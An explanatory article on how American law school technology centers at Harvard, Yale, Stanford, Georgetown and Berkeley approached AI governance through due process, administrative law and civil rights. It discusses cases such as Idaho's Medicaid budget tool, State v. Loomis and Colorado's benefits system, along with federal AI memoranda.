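# Law school technology centers and the legal framing of AI governance

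## Five law school centers and their legal terms

Law school technology centers are research institutes, most of them inside American law schools, whose members study how law applies to computers, networks and data. The best known are at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Georgetown and Berkeley. Most began with copyright on the internet, online speech or privacy. When artificial intelligence became a public issue in the mid-2010s, their scholars approached it through areas of law they already knew: due process, administrative law, civil rights and liability. They usually studied deployed systems, meaning software already in use that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as a formula for public benefits or a program that screens job applicants.

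A separate legal literature later developed on frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. It concerns frontier risk, the risk that these models' capabilities will lead to large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Most of its writers want legal rules that apply before the harm happens.

### The centers

The centers first worked on legal questions raised by the World Wide Web. Culture Digitally's *The Post-Program Era* (2018), a short history of such centers, traces them to the early 1990s, when the web forced lawyers to rethink whole areas of law, and to professors at elite law schools who had come to see themselves as interdisciplinary scholars. The typical center has few permanent faculty and a changing group of fellows, and it produces talks and reports for journalists and policymakers as well as academics.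 Many depend on endowments, grants or corporate sponsorship. Most of the centers at the five schools have also run or worked alongside a clinic, a teaching law office where students represent real clients under supervision.

The Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, founded in 1995, is the oldest of the five. Peter Menell, a Berkeley law professor, had the idea a few years earlier, when technology law meant little besides intellectual property, according to *Flight Path* (Shaw, 2020). He helped recruit a colleague, Robert Merges, and the two pieced together funding with help from Ray Ocampo, an Oracle executive who became the center's first executive director. Privacy, telecommunications and other fields came later. By 2020 the center had 17 faculty co-directors and more than 30 adjunct instructors. One of the professors, Sonia Katyal, had gone to law school to become a civil rights lawyer.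 She told Shaw that the things she cared about in law school, "equal protection, privacy, due process", had become concerns in technology.

The center works closely with Berkeley's Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic, which the faculty voted to create in 2000. Jason Schultz was one of the students who pushed for it. Schultz (2024) writes in *Pam Samuelson and the Emergence of the Technology Law and Policy Clinical Movement* that people in existing clinical programs doubted that technology law was public interest work and suspected that students would end up helping startups raise money. The founders responded by excluding startups, corporations and investors as clients and choosing to represent librarians, activists, journalists, artists and researchers. The Markle Foundation (2000) gave $300,000 to start the clinic. Pamela Samuelson, the Berkeley professor it is named after,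 and her husband, Robert Glushko, endowed it with $2 million. One early case was about whether a company broke copyright law by selling a universal remote for garage doors. The clinic filed briefs for a consumer group, and the company won. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, surveillance replaced copyright as the main worry, and by 2020 the clinic's concerns included police use of doorbell-camera footage.

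Harvard's center is the one that others copied. Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, and Jonathan Zittrain established it in 1996 as the Center on Law and Technology, after a 1994 seminar on internet questions. That date comes from the Berkman Klein Center's *Frequently Asked Questions*; Culture Digitally gives 1997, the year the Berkman family donated $5.4 million. The founders wanted to study cyberspace, including the "need or lack thereof for laws and sanctions" there. Harvard made it a university-wide center in 2008, though its administrative home is still the law school. After a second large gift in 2016, it took its present name, the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. It takes no institutional position on policy, so any "Harvard view" of AI is the view of particular people who work there. It is also much bigger than the usual center. The Berkman Klein Center's 2024–25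 update, *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, lists more than 40 staff and over 30 resident fellows and visiting faculty.

Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic began inside the Berkman Klein Center in 1999 with a handful of students. A main reason for the clinic, according to the center's *Looking Back at 2019-20, The Cyberlaw Clinic's 20th Anniversary Year* (2020), was that many individuals, scholars and nonprofits could not afford the advice on the new law of the internet that large companies could pay for. Harvard Law School's *Cyberlaw Clinic turns 20* calls it the first of its kind, and Schultz says the same of Berkeley's. Harvard started earlier, but its formal program opened only in 2000, when Berkeley's clinic was also taking shape. Their client lists also differ, since Harvard accepts small startups. Copyright dominated Harvard's early docket. Privacy, speech and the effect of technology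 on fundamental rights came later, and the clinic formed its track on algorithms and justice when the center launched an AI initiative in 2017.

Jack Balkin, a scholar of constitutional law and the First Amendment, founded Yale's Information Society Project in 1997 to study law and new information technologies. Stanford Law School's *Jack Balkin*, a speaker's biography, names him as the project's founder and director. In *Seeking Yale ISP Fellows in Innovation and IP Reform*, DeNardis (2008), the project's executive director, sought a postdoctoral fellow to spend a year at the law school researching the effects of intellectual property law and other ways of producing knowledge. The project also administers a clinic for the press, the Media Freedom & Information Access Clinic, which Balkin directs with David Schulz, a media litigator. According to a job notice published by the Clinical Legal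 Education Association (CLEA), Yale created the clinic in 2009 because news organizations could no longer fight as hard as they once had for their sources and for access to government information.

Stanford has three bodies with different purposes. Lawrence Lessig, an early professor at Harvard's center, moved to Stanford and founded the Center for Internet and Society in 2000. According to its *About Us* page, the center studies how technology and law together can help or harm public goods such as free speech, privacy and scientific inquiry. The page lists a faculty director, Barbara van Schewick, one associate director and outside affiliates. In 2009 the center also had a Cyberlaw Clinic, which took cases on civil rights and technology.

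CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, builds technology for the legal system. Stanford's law school and computer science department started it together in 2005. Stanford Law School's *CodeX at 20* names Roland Vogl, a lawyer, and Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist, as its leaders. A professor affiliated with CodeX directs Stanford's intellectual property and innovation clinic. Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) works with government. Its founder, the law professor Daniel Ho, has directed it since 2018, according to Justia's *Daniel E. Ho*. Its engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers partner with public agencies, according to Stanford RegLab's *About*, and some of its findings have changed what those agencies do. In 2023 the Internal Revenue Service overhauled how it selects taxpayers for audit after RegLab researchers found racial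 disparities.

Georgetown came to the subject last, through privacy. Its Center on Privacy & Technology opened in 2014 under Alvaro Bedoya, who had been chief counsel to the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy. Four law professors formed the initial faculty, and IAPP's *Georgetown Law Center aims to bridge the gap between technologists and privacy* reports that much of the money came from the Ford Foundation. Bedoya set out to expose how surveillance falls hardest on people of color and immigrants, and in 2016 he co-wrote *The Perpetual Line-Up*, an investigation of police face recognition. He also directed Georgetown's Federal Legislation Clinic, where Emily Tucker, the center's current executive director, taught. The center has since stopped using the term "artificial intelligence". According to Digital Government Hub's summary, the center argues that the phrase hides the people responsible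 for a system and exaggerates what the technology can do.

Georgetown's second center, the Institute for Technology Law & Policy, opened in November 2016 under Alexandra Reeve Givens. Georgetown Law (2016) announced that its first subjects would be intellectual property, telecommunications policy and access to justice. As of 2026, professors Julie Cohen, Paul Ohm and Tanina Rostain direct it, advised by nearly 20 faculty members. It works with two clinics, one for communications and technology law and one for intellectual property and information policy. Georgetown Law (2026) counts 17 courses on AI among its more than 70 on technology.

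### The legal terms

Two of the terms these scholars applied to AI concern government. Due process is the constitutional rule that government must give fair procedure, usually notice and a hearing, before it takes away life, liberty or property. A city that wants to stop a family's welfare payments must first tell the family why and let it answer. The rule binds public bodies, so a private company that closes someone's account does not normally owe due process. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, US courts set aside agency action that lacks a reasoned explanation. If an environmental agency sets a pollution limit that contradicts its own data and gives no reason, a court can strike the limit down without finding it unwise, because the test concerns the agency's reasons and evidence. State courts apply similar tests to state agencies.

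Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on protected groups, without proof of intent. For example, a warehouse that requires every clerk to lift a very heavy weight may face a disparate impact claim if the rule excludes far more women than men and clerks seldom lift anything. Such claims are available only where a statute allows them, as US law does for employment, and an employer can defend the rule by showing that the job requires it.

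Three more terms belong to the law of liability, which determines who pays for an injury. Negligence is failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable because a careful driver would have been watching the road. Strict liability applies regardless of the care taken. The standard example is a demolition company, which must pay for a neighbor's cracked walls however carefully it set the explosives. Products liability holds manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, such as a ladder that collapses because of a bad weld. Which of these applies determines what an injured person has to prove. In a negligence case, the injured person must prove, among other things, what a reasonable company would have done, which is hard to establish for a technology with no settled practice.

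None of this helps a person who lacks standing. To sue in federal court, a person must show an actual or imminent injury of their own. An applicant whom a bank turned down because of a faulty credit score can sue over the score, but merely believing that such scores are dangerous is not enough.

The last distinction is timing. Ex ante regulation sets rules that apply before harm occurs, such as requirements for licenses, tests and audits. Ex post liability is payment that a court orders after harm has occurred. A building code that requires sprinklers is ex ante, and a judgment against the landlord after a fire is ex post. Liability can also affect conduct before any harm occurs, since a landlord who fears a judgment may install sprinklers that no code requires.

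### A care formula and a pathogen

Suppose a state pays for an aide to spend eight hours a day with a disabled patient at home. The state then adopts a formula that uses a questionnaire to set hours of care, and the patient's hours drop to five. The formula is a deployed system, and almost every term above applies to it. Because the patient was receiving care under a public program, a court applying due process would ask whether she got a notice she could understand and a real chance to contest the cut. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the agency must explain why the formula weights her answers as it does. If the formula cuts more hours for patients of one race than for others with the same needs, there may be a disparate impact claim. If the contractor made a programming error, there may be a negligence claim. The patient clearly has standing because she has lost three hours of care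 a day and a court can order the state to restore them.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that could help a person with little training design a pathogen, but nobody has yet used it that way. The government has taken nothing from anyone, so no one has a due process claim, and there is no agency decision for a judge to review. Disparate impact doesn't apply because the danger is to everybody. A worried citizen almost certainly lacks standing. After an outbreak, the survivors could sue, but they would have to trace the disease back to the model and overcome the objection that a criminal chose to release the pathogen. They might then find the company judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay the damages.

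Most of the remaining legal questions concern what happens before any harm occurs. They include who may require a test of the model, what result should stop its release, and how likely a disaster must be before an official can hold back a product that has hurt no one. The older legal terms also apply here, but with the parties reversed, because a company whose model an agency blocks can demand a hearing and challenge the agency's reasons as arbitrary.

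The contrast is between kinds of legal problem, and the same software can present both. A state could use a frontier model to set care hours, and the patient would have the same complaints as before. Ex ante regulation is also not limited to frontier risk. Katyal, who was concerned about bias against vulnerable groups, proposed that AI developers write impact statements loosely modeled on those that federal law requires for projects affecting the environment.

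Over the past decade the centers worked mostly on problems like the patient's. One exception came in June 2025, when Ho and other members of Stanford RegLab contributed to a report on frontier models by a California policy working group, according to the lab's *News*. Why did institutions with such a broad interest in technology concentrate on systems already in use? Which legal scholars, at the Institute for Law & AI and elsewhere, began studying the danger from frontier models, and what led them to it?

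## Due process and administrative law: justifying automated government decisions

Much of the centers' work on AI has concerned government and rests on an argument about state power. A customer who distrusts one bank's software can try another bank, but a disabled woman whose state cuts her Medicaid care has no rival program to apply to. The same state can also garnish her wages, take her license or imprison her. American law limits that power largely by requiring officials to explain their decisions to the people affected and, if challenged, to a court. Agencies that use software to make decisions can unintentionally end up binding people to outcomes that nobody in the agency can explain.

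Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) gave the argument its standard form, well before the centers had AI programs. Citron was then an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, and she presented an early version of the paper at Harvard's center.

### How code makes policy

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 is a rule because the outcome follows once the speed is known, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard because somebody has to judge what it means on a wet road at night. In Citron's account, software can only apply rules, because its outcome for any set of facts is fixed in advance. An agency that automates a policy calling for judgment therefore needs someone to replace the judgment with a list of conditions, usually a programmer with no training in the policy. Federal law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children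 to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit without the exceptions.

An automated system can remove caseworkers' discretion simply by leaving an option off a form. In Florida in 2005, relatives raising a child could not apply for benefits on the child's behalf, although state law entitled them to, because the online form had no option for them. Caseworkers couldn't make an exception, since the form was the only way to apply.

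Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, which the state launched in September 2004 after a twenty-day trial in a few counties. By April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income limits that no law authorized, and another denied it to pregnant women. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Colorado's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year later, when the national rate was 5.5%.

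People affected by these errors got neither a hearing nor a chance to comment, even though Colorado's software was both deciding individual cases and making general rules. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that property owners were entitled to a hearing when the city taxed them because of their particular circumstances. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic*, it held that nobody has a right to a hearing on a tax increase that applies to everyone, since a whole city can't be heard one by one. Congress later gave the public a substitute by requiring agencies, in most cases, to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them.

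The article gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can raise her food stamps. A caseworker enters her details, including whether she is a "beggar", a question that appears in no federal or state policy, and the system does not class her as homeless. The caseworker may have misdescribed the stay with her sister, or a programmer may have coded a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives, but she cannot find out which. If the facts were wrong, she is entitled to a hearing about them. If the rule was wrong, the public should have had the chance to comment on it.

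Notice fails for the same reason. Colorado's system could display "Eligibility Denied" to a caseworker without giving the grounds, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. The designers had left out an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each result, so workers could not reconstruct a decision. A hearing is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to dispute, and of even less use if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. Citron drew on psychological research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalized the computers' decisions but missed vast numbers of errors.

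An expert who could read the code might persuade a hearing officer, but the law makes it hard for a claimant to get one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken deprivation, together with the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to examine the software and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. That case alone doesn't justify the expense. But if the expert finds a bad rule that would take $3,000 from each of 2,000 other people, correcting it saves them $6 million, and applying the correction to each new case costs almost nothing. A judge who considers only the claimant would count the expert's full fee but only $3,000 of the more than $6 million in benefits.

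Citron wanted judges to count those later cases. She also proposed that every system keep an audit trail, so that an agency could write a notice explaining the result. Agencies would train hearing officers about automation bias and make them state in detail where they relied on the computer. Because public comment on every coding choice would be impossible, vendors would publish their source code, and agencies would test each system on hypothetical cases written by independent policy experts, both before launch and whenever the policy changed. People would still make decisions that depend on extenuating circumstances. Citron preferred well-built software where consistency matters more than discretion, and she accepted that some code, such as that behind the No Fly list, might have to stay secret for security reasons.

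### Yale's records requests in Connecticut

Most of this depends on outsiders knowing which systems an agency runs. Students in Yale's Media Freedom & Information Access Clinic tried to find out in Connecticut by sending public records requests to the state's departments of children and families, education, and administrative services. According to CT Mirror, they asked which algorithms the departments used, what these cost, whether they were effective and who reviewed them. Fox News reported that some of the agencies did not release full information.

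The clinic published its findings in January 2022 (Inside Investigator, *Government's use of algorithms subject of new report, pending legislation*). It concluded that the state's disclosure law was too weak for meaningful public oversight. It also found that agencies "do not adequately assess the effectiveness and reliability of algorithms" (quoted in Nashua Telegraph, *Panel*, 2023). The second finding is more serious for due process, because a better records law can force an agency to hand over an evaluation only if the agency has done one.

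The state education department spent more than $650,000 to acquire an algorithm that assigns students to schools in Hartford, according to CT News Junkie's *Shedding Light on Algorithms* (2023). It then refused requests for the source code and for an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the underlying method in 1962. It matches families' rankings of schools with each school's priorities among students. Parents would want to know how the state sets those priorities. In April 2021, the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman asked the department what data it used in school lotteries and how it weighted them. The department released some records and withheld others as trade secrets. A court later relied on a different exemption, for records connected to pending litigation, Inside Investigator reported.

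The findings came from a small sample, three departments in one state, but they had some effect. In 2023 a Connecticut advisory committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights recommended that the state check systems for bias before using them, commission regular independent audits and publish the results, and amend its records law to cover data on agencies' algorithms. Later that year the legislature required an annual public inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use.

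### Idaho's care budgets

The best court test of the due process argument is a class action over Medicaid in Idaho. The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who qualified for institutional care but chose to live at home or in their communities. Their program had about 3,600 participants. Each year an assessor visited each participant, filled in a roughly six-page form about needs such as feeding and mobility, and typed the answers into a computer. The state's "budget tool" then calculated the most that Medicaid would spend on that person.

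The software calculated budgets using simple arithmetic. One plaintiff's calculation for 2011–12 started from a constant of $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a running total of $30,167.94, then adjusted for her other needs in the same way. The state had changed the constant, the variables and their weights in July 2011. The constant had previously been $54,965, according to Courthouse News, so it fell by more than half, but budgets did not all fall by that proportion because the weights also changed. Participants received only their new budget figure, with no explanation of why it was lower, according to Midpage's summary of the case. When they asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented them.

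The federal district court stopped the cuts while the case went on. In 2015 the appeals court upheld that order, ruling that participants had a property interest in their benefits and that the notices were inadequate. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill evaluated the formula under the *Mathews* test in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*.

The private interest was not in dispute. A cut in care is a serious loss to someone who cannot eat or dress without help.

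Much of the opinion concerned the risk of error. To build the tool, the state started with the records of 3,512 participants and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds of others had identification numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (The opinion puts the unused share at 66%, which fits only if the first 1,300 discarded records are excluded from the total.) The state replied that 733 was enough for statistical significance. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found, and the state's own analyst had found one region substantially underrepresented.

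State officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to 10% or 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed, but that does not help people whose budgets are too small. The state had previously let staff reconsider budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reconsidered. That figure overstates the tool's overall error rate, because people with the worst budgets were presumably the most likely to ask. But it does show that staff had been catching many mistakes before the state abolished their review.

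Participants could still appeal their budgets, but few could use the process. They had to show that a larger budget was necessary for their "health and safety", a phrase the state had never defined. A program manager decided the first stage on her own judgment and gave no reasons for a refusal. The hearing officer at the next stage could send the matter back but could not change a budget. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state did not specifically pay anyone to help with appeals. The program manager testified that she was not aware of the state doing anything to make sure that people with no one to help them could appeal.

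Winmill then weighed extra safeguards against their cost to the state. Written standards would take some money to draft but would make hearings quicker. It was harder to decide whether participants should be able to copy the booklet of about 20 pages that assessors used to score their abilities and behavior, and use it at hearings. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and the assessor added up and copied the scores by hand. Participants could only look at the booklet, because the publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers to give. The judge decided that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, which a court could protect by disclosing only the scoring pages and ordering the parties to keep them confidential.

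The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He gave the state 90 days to file four plans: to let participants use the booklet in appeals, to find each of them a competent helper, to define "health and safety", and to improve and regularly test the tool. He also gave preliminary approval to a partial settlement that opened the state's budget methods to public inspection.

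The plaintiffs lost their discrimination claim. They argued that the state limited their budgets in a way it did not limit the budgets of people in institutions or with other disabilities, but the judge found that every group faced limits. He also refused to rule that every cut made for budget reasons would unlawfully put them at risk of being institutionalized, because that depended on each person's circumstances.

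Winning on due process didn't get the plaintiffs a new formula either. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the old one, and Winmill left the parties to work it out, with some reason, since a judge is badly placed to design a care budget. The ACLU of Idaho's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, reports that the state had still not put a fair system in place years after the 2016 settlement, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. "Fair" is the plaintiffs' lawyers' word, but the delay isn't in doubt. The suit also delayed testing. The program manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice during the litigation.

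### Houston and Wisconsin

Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had raised students' test scores, and it could fire teachers over low results. The company kept its formula secret, even from the district. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The court rejected their equal protection claim. It also rejected their claim that judging teachers by such scores was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use quite imprecise methods. The district later settled.

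In *State v. Loomis* (2016), by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence imposed after the trial judge had seen a report from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that a person will commit another crime. The defendant, Eric Loomis, objected that he could not challenge a secret formula, that the score described groups rather than him, and that the software took account of his sex. The court rejected all three objections but restricted how the scores may be used. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the report must carry written warnings, including one about possible racial bias. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

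The cases differ largely in how much the software decided. In Idaho it set the budget, while in Wisconsin the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Courts can work with that distinction, but it depends on a judge's account of his own reasoning. If Citron was right about automation bias, a score can influence someone who sincerely believes it didn't. An agency can also avoid much legal trouble by having an employee sign off on each result.

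### Federal agencies and the case for benchmarking

These disputes involved state and local bodies. There was no good account of how federal agencies used AI until a 2020 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the 142 most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies. Its lead authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, and three legal scholars from Stanford and New York University. Cuéllar later took up frontier risk.

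They found that 45% of the agencies had experimented with AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission used it to pick targets for enforcement, the Social Security Administration to correct errors in its decisions, and the Postal Service to read handwriting. Computer scientists at Stanford rated only 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated, though many had too little public information to judge clearly. They were glad to find that agency staff had built 53% of the profiled uses themselves, because people who know a program are more likely to build tools that fit it and obey the law.

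Engstrom and colleagues also expected administrative law to shape agencies' use of AI more than the constitutional limits that dominated public debate. That expectation is reasonable because due process applies when government takes something from a particular person, and a program that sorts consumer complaints or codes workplace injury reports takes nothing from anyone. Administrative law's duty to act on evidence and give reasons is broader, but courts have long left agencies wide discretion over whom to investigate, which many enforcement tools help decide. The best-known court victories so far, in Idaho and Houston, relied on due process. They don't refute the forecast, since the federal statute on agency procedure does not apply to states or school districts.

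They were more cautious about transparency than Citron was. Publishing the technical details may suit a system that allocates benefits, but a company that learns how the tax or securities authorities choose their targets can use that knowledge to avoid detection, and large companies are better at this than small ones.

One of their proposals, which they called benchmarking, does not require anyone to understand the software. An agency would have people decide a random sample of cases and compare the results with the algorithm's. Suppose an agency has 10,000 applications for a benefit. It gives 500, drawn at random, to caseworkers who never see what the algorithm would have decided, and the algorithm decides the other 9,500. The caseworkers deny 110 of their applications, or 22%, and the algorithm denies 30% of its own.

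Some gap could arise by chance, because the 500 might include unusually strong applications. The standard error, the usual measure of this chance variation, is the square root of 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 500, or about 1.85 percentage points. In roughly 95 samples out of 100, the result will fall within two standard errors, about 3.7 points, of the denial rate caseworkers would have reached on all 10,000 applications. That rate therefore probably lies between 18.3% and 25.7%, well below the algorithm's 30%. Allowing for chance in the algorithm's 9,500 cases too widens the margin only to about 3.8 points. The 8-point gap means the algorithm denied roughly 760 people whom caseworkers would probably have approved.

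Because the agency chose the 500 at random, it can rule out the possibility that the algorithm got harder cases. But it cannot tell from the totals who was right. The caseworkers may have been too lenient, or the algorithm may have applied a strict rule that they routinely ignored. To find out, the agency would need experts to review a sample of decisions from both groups without knowing who made them. Random assignment can also detect automation bias if the agency shows the algorithm's recommendation to only some caseworkers, chosen at random, and measures how much their decisions differ from those of the others.

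If Idaho had done something like this in 2011, it would have known within months how often its formula fell short. This would have required a few hundred assessments by hand, and the state was already paying staff to reconsider budgets.

### Buying software and settling policy

Agencies often don't know what is in the systems they buy, and the way they buy them makes this more likely. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) examines this problem, starting with *Loomis*. Both Mulligan and Bamberger were faculty directors of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. Wisconsin told the courts that COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same sex, but nobody could establish during the case how the software used sex in its calculations. Wisconsin judges may not use a defendant's sex as a factor in sentencing. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that state officials had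 ever discussed the issue, and concluded that the vendor had decided it for them.

Wisconsin was not unusual. The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent records requests to 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it had been developed. Most of the others had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how they would tell whether it had solved it.

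Machine learning makes the difficulty worse than it was in Colorado, where a programmer had written each bad rule and an expert could find it. A machine learning system derives patterns from past data, and people make policy when they choose what it should predict, which records it learns from and which mistakes matter most. For example, a county might buy software that flags families for child welfare investigations. A lower threshold for flagging would catch more children in danger but also send investigators to more innocent homes. Deciding how many needless investigations are justified to rescue one child is a highly political choice, and the vendor may have already made it by setting the default threshold.

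If the county adopted that threshold as a written policy, the law might require public notice, a chance for the public to comment, and a statement of reasons. Purchasing law has other aims, such as a good price and fair competition among bidders. Usually only a losing bidder has standing to challenge a contract, so a family flagged by the software generally can't contest the purchase.

Mulligan and Bamberger argue that design choices an agency makes unknowingly when it adopts an automated system can fail arbitrary-and-capricious review, because the agency cannot give a reasoned explanation for them. They would treat a design choice as policy if it limits the agency's later discretion or settles a question of values. They would also have the agency bring in technical experts, publish an impact assessment and hear from the public before adopting a system.

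They also want "contestable design", meaning software that lets people see its value judgments and keep questioning them as the system changes. In the child welfare software, a screen might display the threshold and the expected number of false alarms, prompt the caseworker for a view before showing the score, and record disagreements so that officials can revisit the setting. This improves on an audit trail, which explains a decision after somebody has made it. But it relies on caseworkers with the time and confidence to disagree, and a busy office may have few such caseworkers.

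The plan also depended on expertise inside government. Mulligan and Bamberger used two federal technology teams, the US Digital Service and 18F, as models. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service and closed 18F.

### Human officials also make mistakes

One objection is that all this holds software to a standard that people don't meet. Caseworkers misread rules, lose documents, have prejudices and write bad letters. The evidence for this is strong, and some of the best comes from scholars who want legal limits on AI. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 state agencies wrongly handled, or failed to explain adequately, nearly half of their denials of food assistance. During the pandemic, claims for unemployment benefits rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it would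 need at least three times its staff, but it got only 42% more. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants waited more than a month for their money, and some of them might gladly have accepted a faster system with a few faults.

Citron anticipated the objection and conceded part of it. She wrote that errors in code probably help some people and hurt others, whereas a prejudiced official keeps harming the same group. She suggested software that lists the factors an official should consider and requires written reasons for the decision. This only partly answers the objection, because an official can write a respectable reason for a prejudiced decision.

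A better reply is that a careless caseworker harms only the people on one caseload, while a software error affects everyone it applies to. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud accused nearly 40,000 people who had applied for benefits, and Ho and colleagues put its error rate at 93%. Scale also makes software easier to repair, since one correction fixes every later case, but only if somebody is looking for the error.

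The food assistance figure can't be compared with Michigan's 93%, because it counts bad notices as well as wrong decisions. It also doesn't measure human error alone. By 2008 every state had automated a significant part of its benefits programs, so software presumably caused some of those failures. Colorado offers a closer comparison, between the old arrangement and the new one in the same state. The new software did worse, but this is only one state, and its system was unusually bad.

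Ho and colleagues conclude that agencies should test software against the people it replaces. Under *Mathews*, judges must already consider the risk of a mistaken deprivation, and nobody can know whether software raises or lowers that risk without testing both. They think an agency that adopts AI without such an evaluation probably both violates due process and acts arbitrarily. They point out that agencies are able to do this, since the Internal Revenue Service has long evaluated its telephone help line, which came to include machine assistance. Their approach would also relieve individual plaintiffs of some of the burden of establishing the facts. Idaho's participants had to litigate for four years to establish facts that the state could have collected itself, and their lawyers had earned $400,000 in fees by then.

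The objection therefore defeats any general preference for human decision-makers, but it is a much weaker argument against the duty to give reasons. Suppose a formula is right 95% of the time and caseworkers are right 90% of the time. The state should probably use the formula, but the 5% of people it gets wrong still need to know why it cut their care, because otherwise they cannot show that it was wrong.

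### Federal rules in 2026

Some of these ideas are now federal policy. The main rules are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget that replaced a Biden administration version. The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Software that decides who gets a federal disability benefit would normally qualify.

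Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for such systems. They must test a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who operate it and make sure a person can intervene. They must also ask users and the public for feedback and give people harmed by a decision a way to seek human review or appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Agencies must also list most of their uses of AI in an annual public inventory.

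A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor what they buy and meet the minimum practices for high-impact uses. A July 2025 executive order added conditions for large language models, which vendors must design to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Mulligan and Bamberger had warned that purchasing can settle policy out of public view, but here the White House was doing so openly.

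The memorandum adopts much of what the scholars asked for, including testing, impact assessments and appeals. It doesn't require agencies to have people decide a random sample of cases, so an agency can comply without learning how its software compares with its staff. The agency's own officials judge whether it has complied, and a later administration can rewrite the rules without going to Congress. The rules also bind only federal agencies, so they wouldn't cover Idaho's care budgets, Hartford's school assignments, Houston's teacher scores or Wisconsin's sentencing reports.

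## Civil rights: discrimination by automated systems

A state agency can explain its formula clearly, give every applicant a prompt hearing and still turn away far more Black applicants than white ones. Due process seldom addresses such disparities, and it doesn't bind private employers, banks or landlords. Katyal at Berkeley and Bedoya at Georgetown started instead from civil rights law.

The case for making equal treatment the first task of AI governance begins with how software learns. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions tends to repeat the preferences behind them, even if nobody at the company is prejudiced today. It can also spread those preferences, because an applicant rejected by a biased manager can apply elsewhere, but other employers may use the same program. Workday, whose hiring tools are the subject of a major discrimination lawsuit, says that more than 11,500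 organizations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Market pressure is unlikely to fix the problem, since vendors sell to employers and rejected applicants may never learn that a program scored them.

These losses are also happening now to people a court can identify, and there is already a law against them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) points out that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 predates the machine scoring of résumés but provides a test for any screening device: whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination.

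### Police face recognition

Before 2016, critics of police face recognition had little evidence beyond anecdotes and an occasional statistic from a government report, according to the HKS Spotlight case study *Perpetual Line-Up*. To fill that gap, Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle (2016) sent 106 public records requests to police agencies and interviewed dozens of people for *The Perpetual Line-Up*, their report for Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology. Identity Week reported that 52 agencies acknowledged using the technology and that only one of them had first obtained a legislature's approval.

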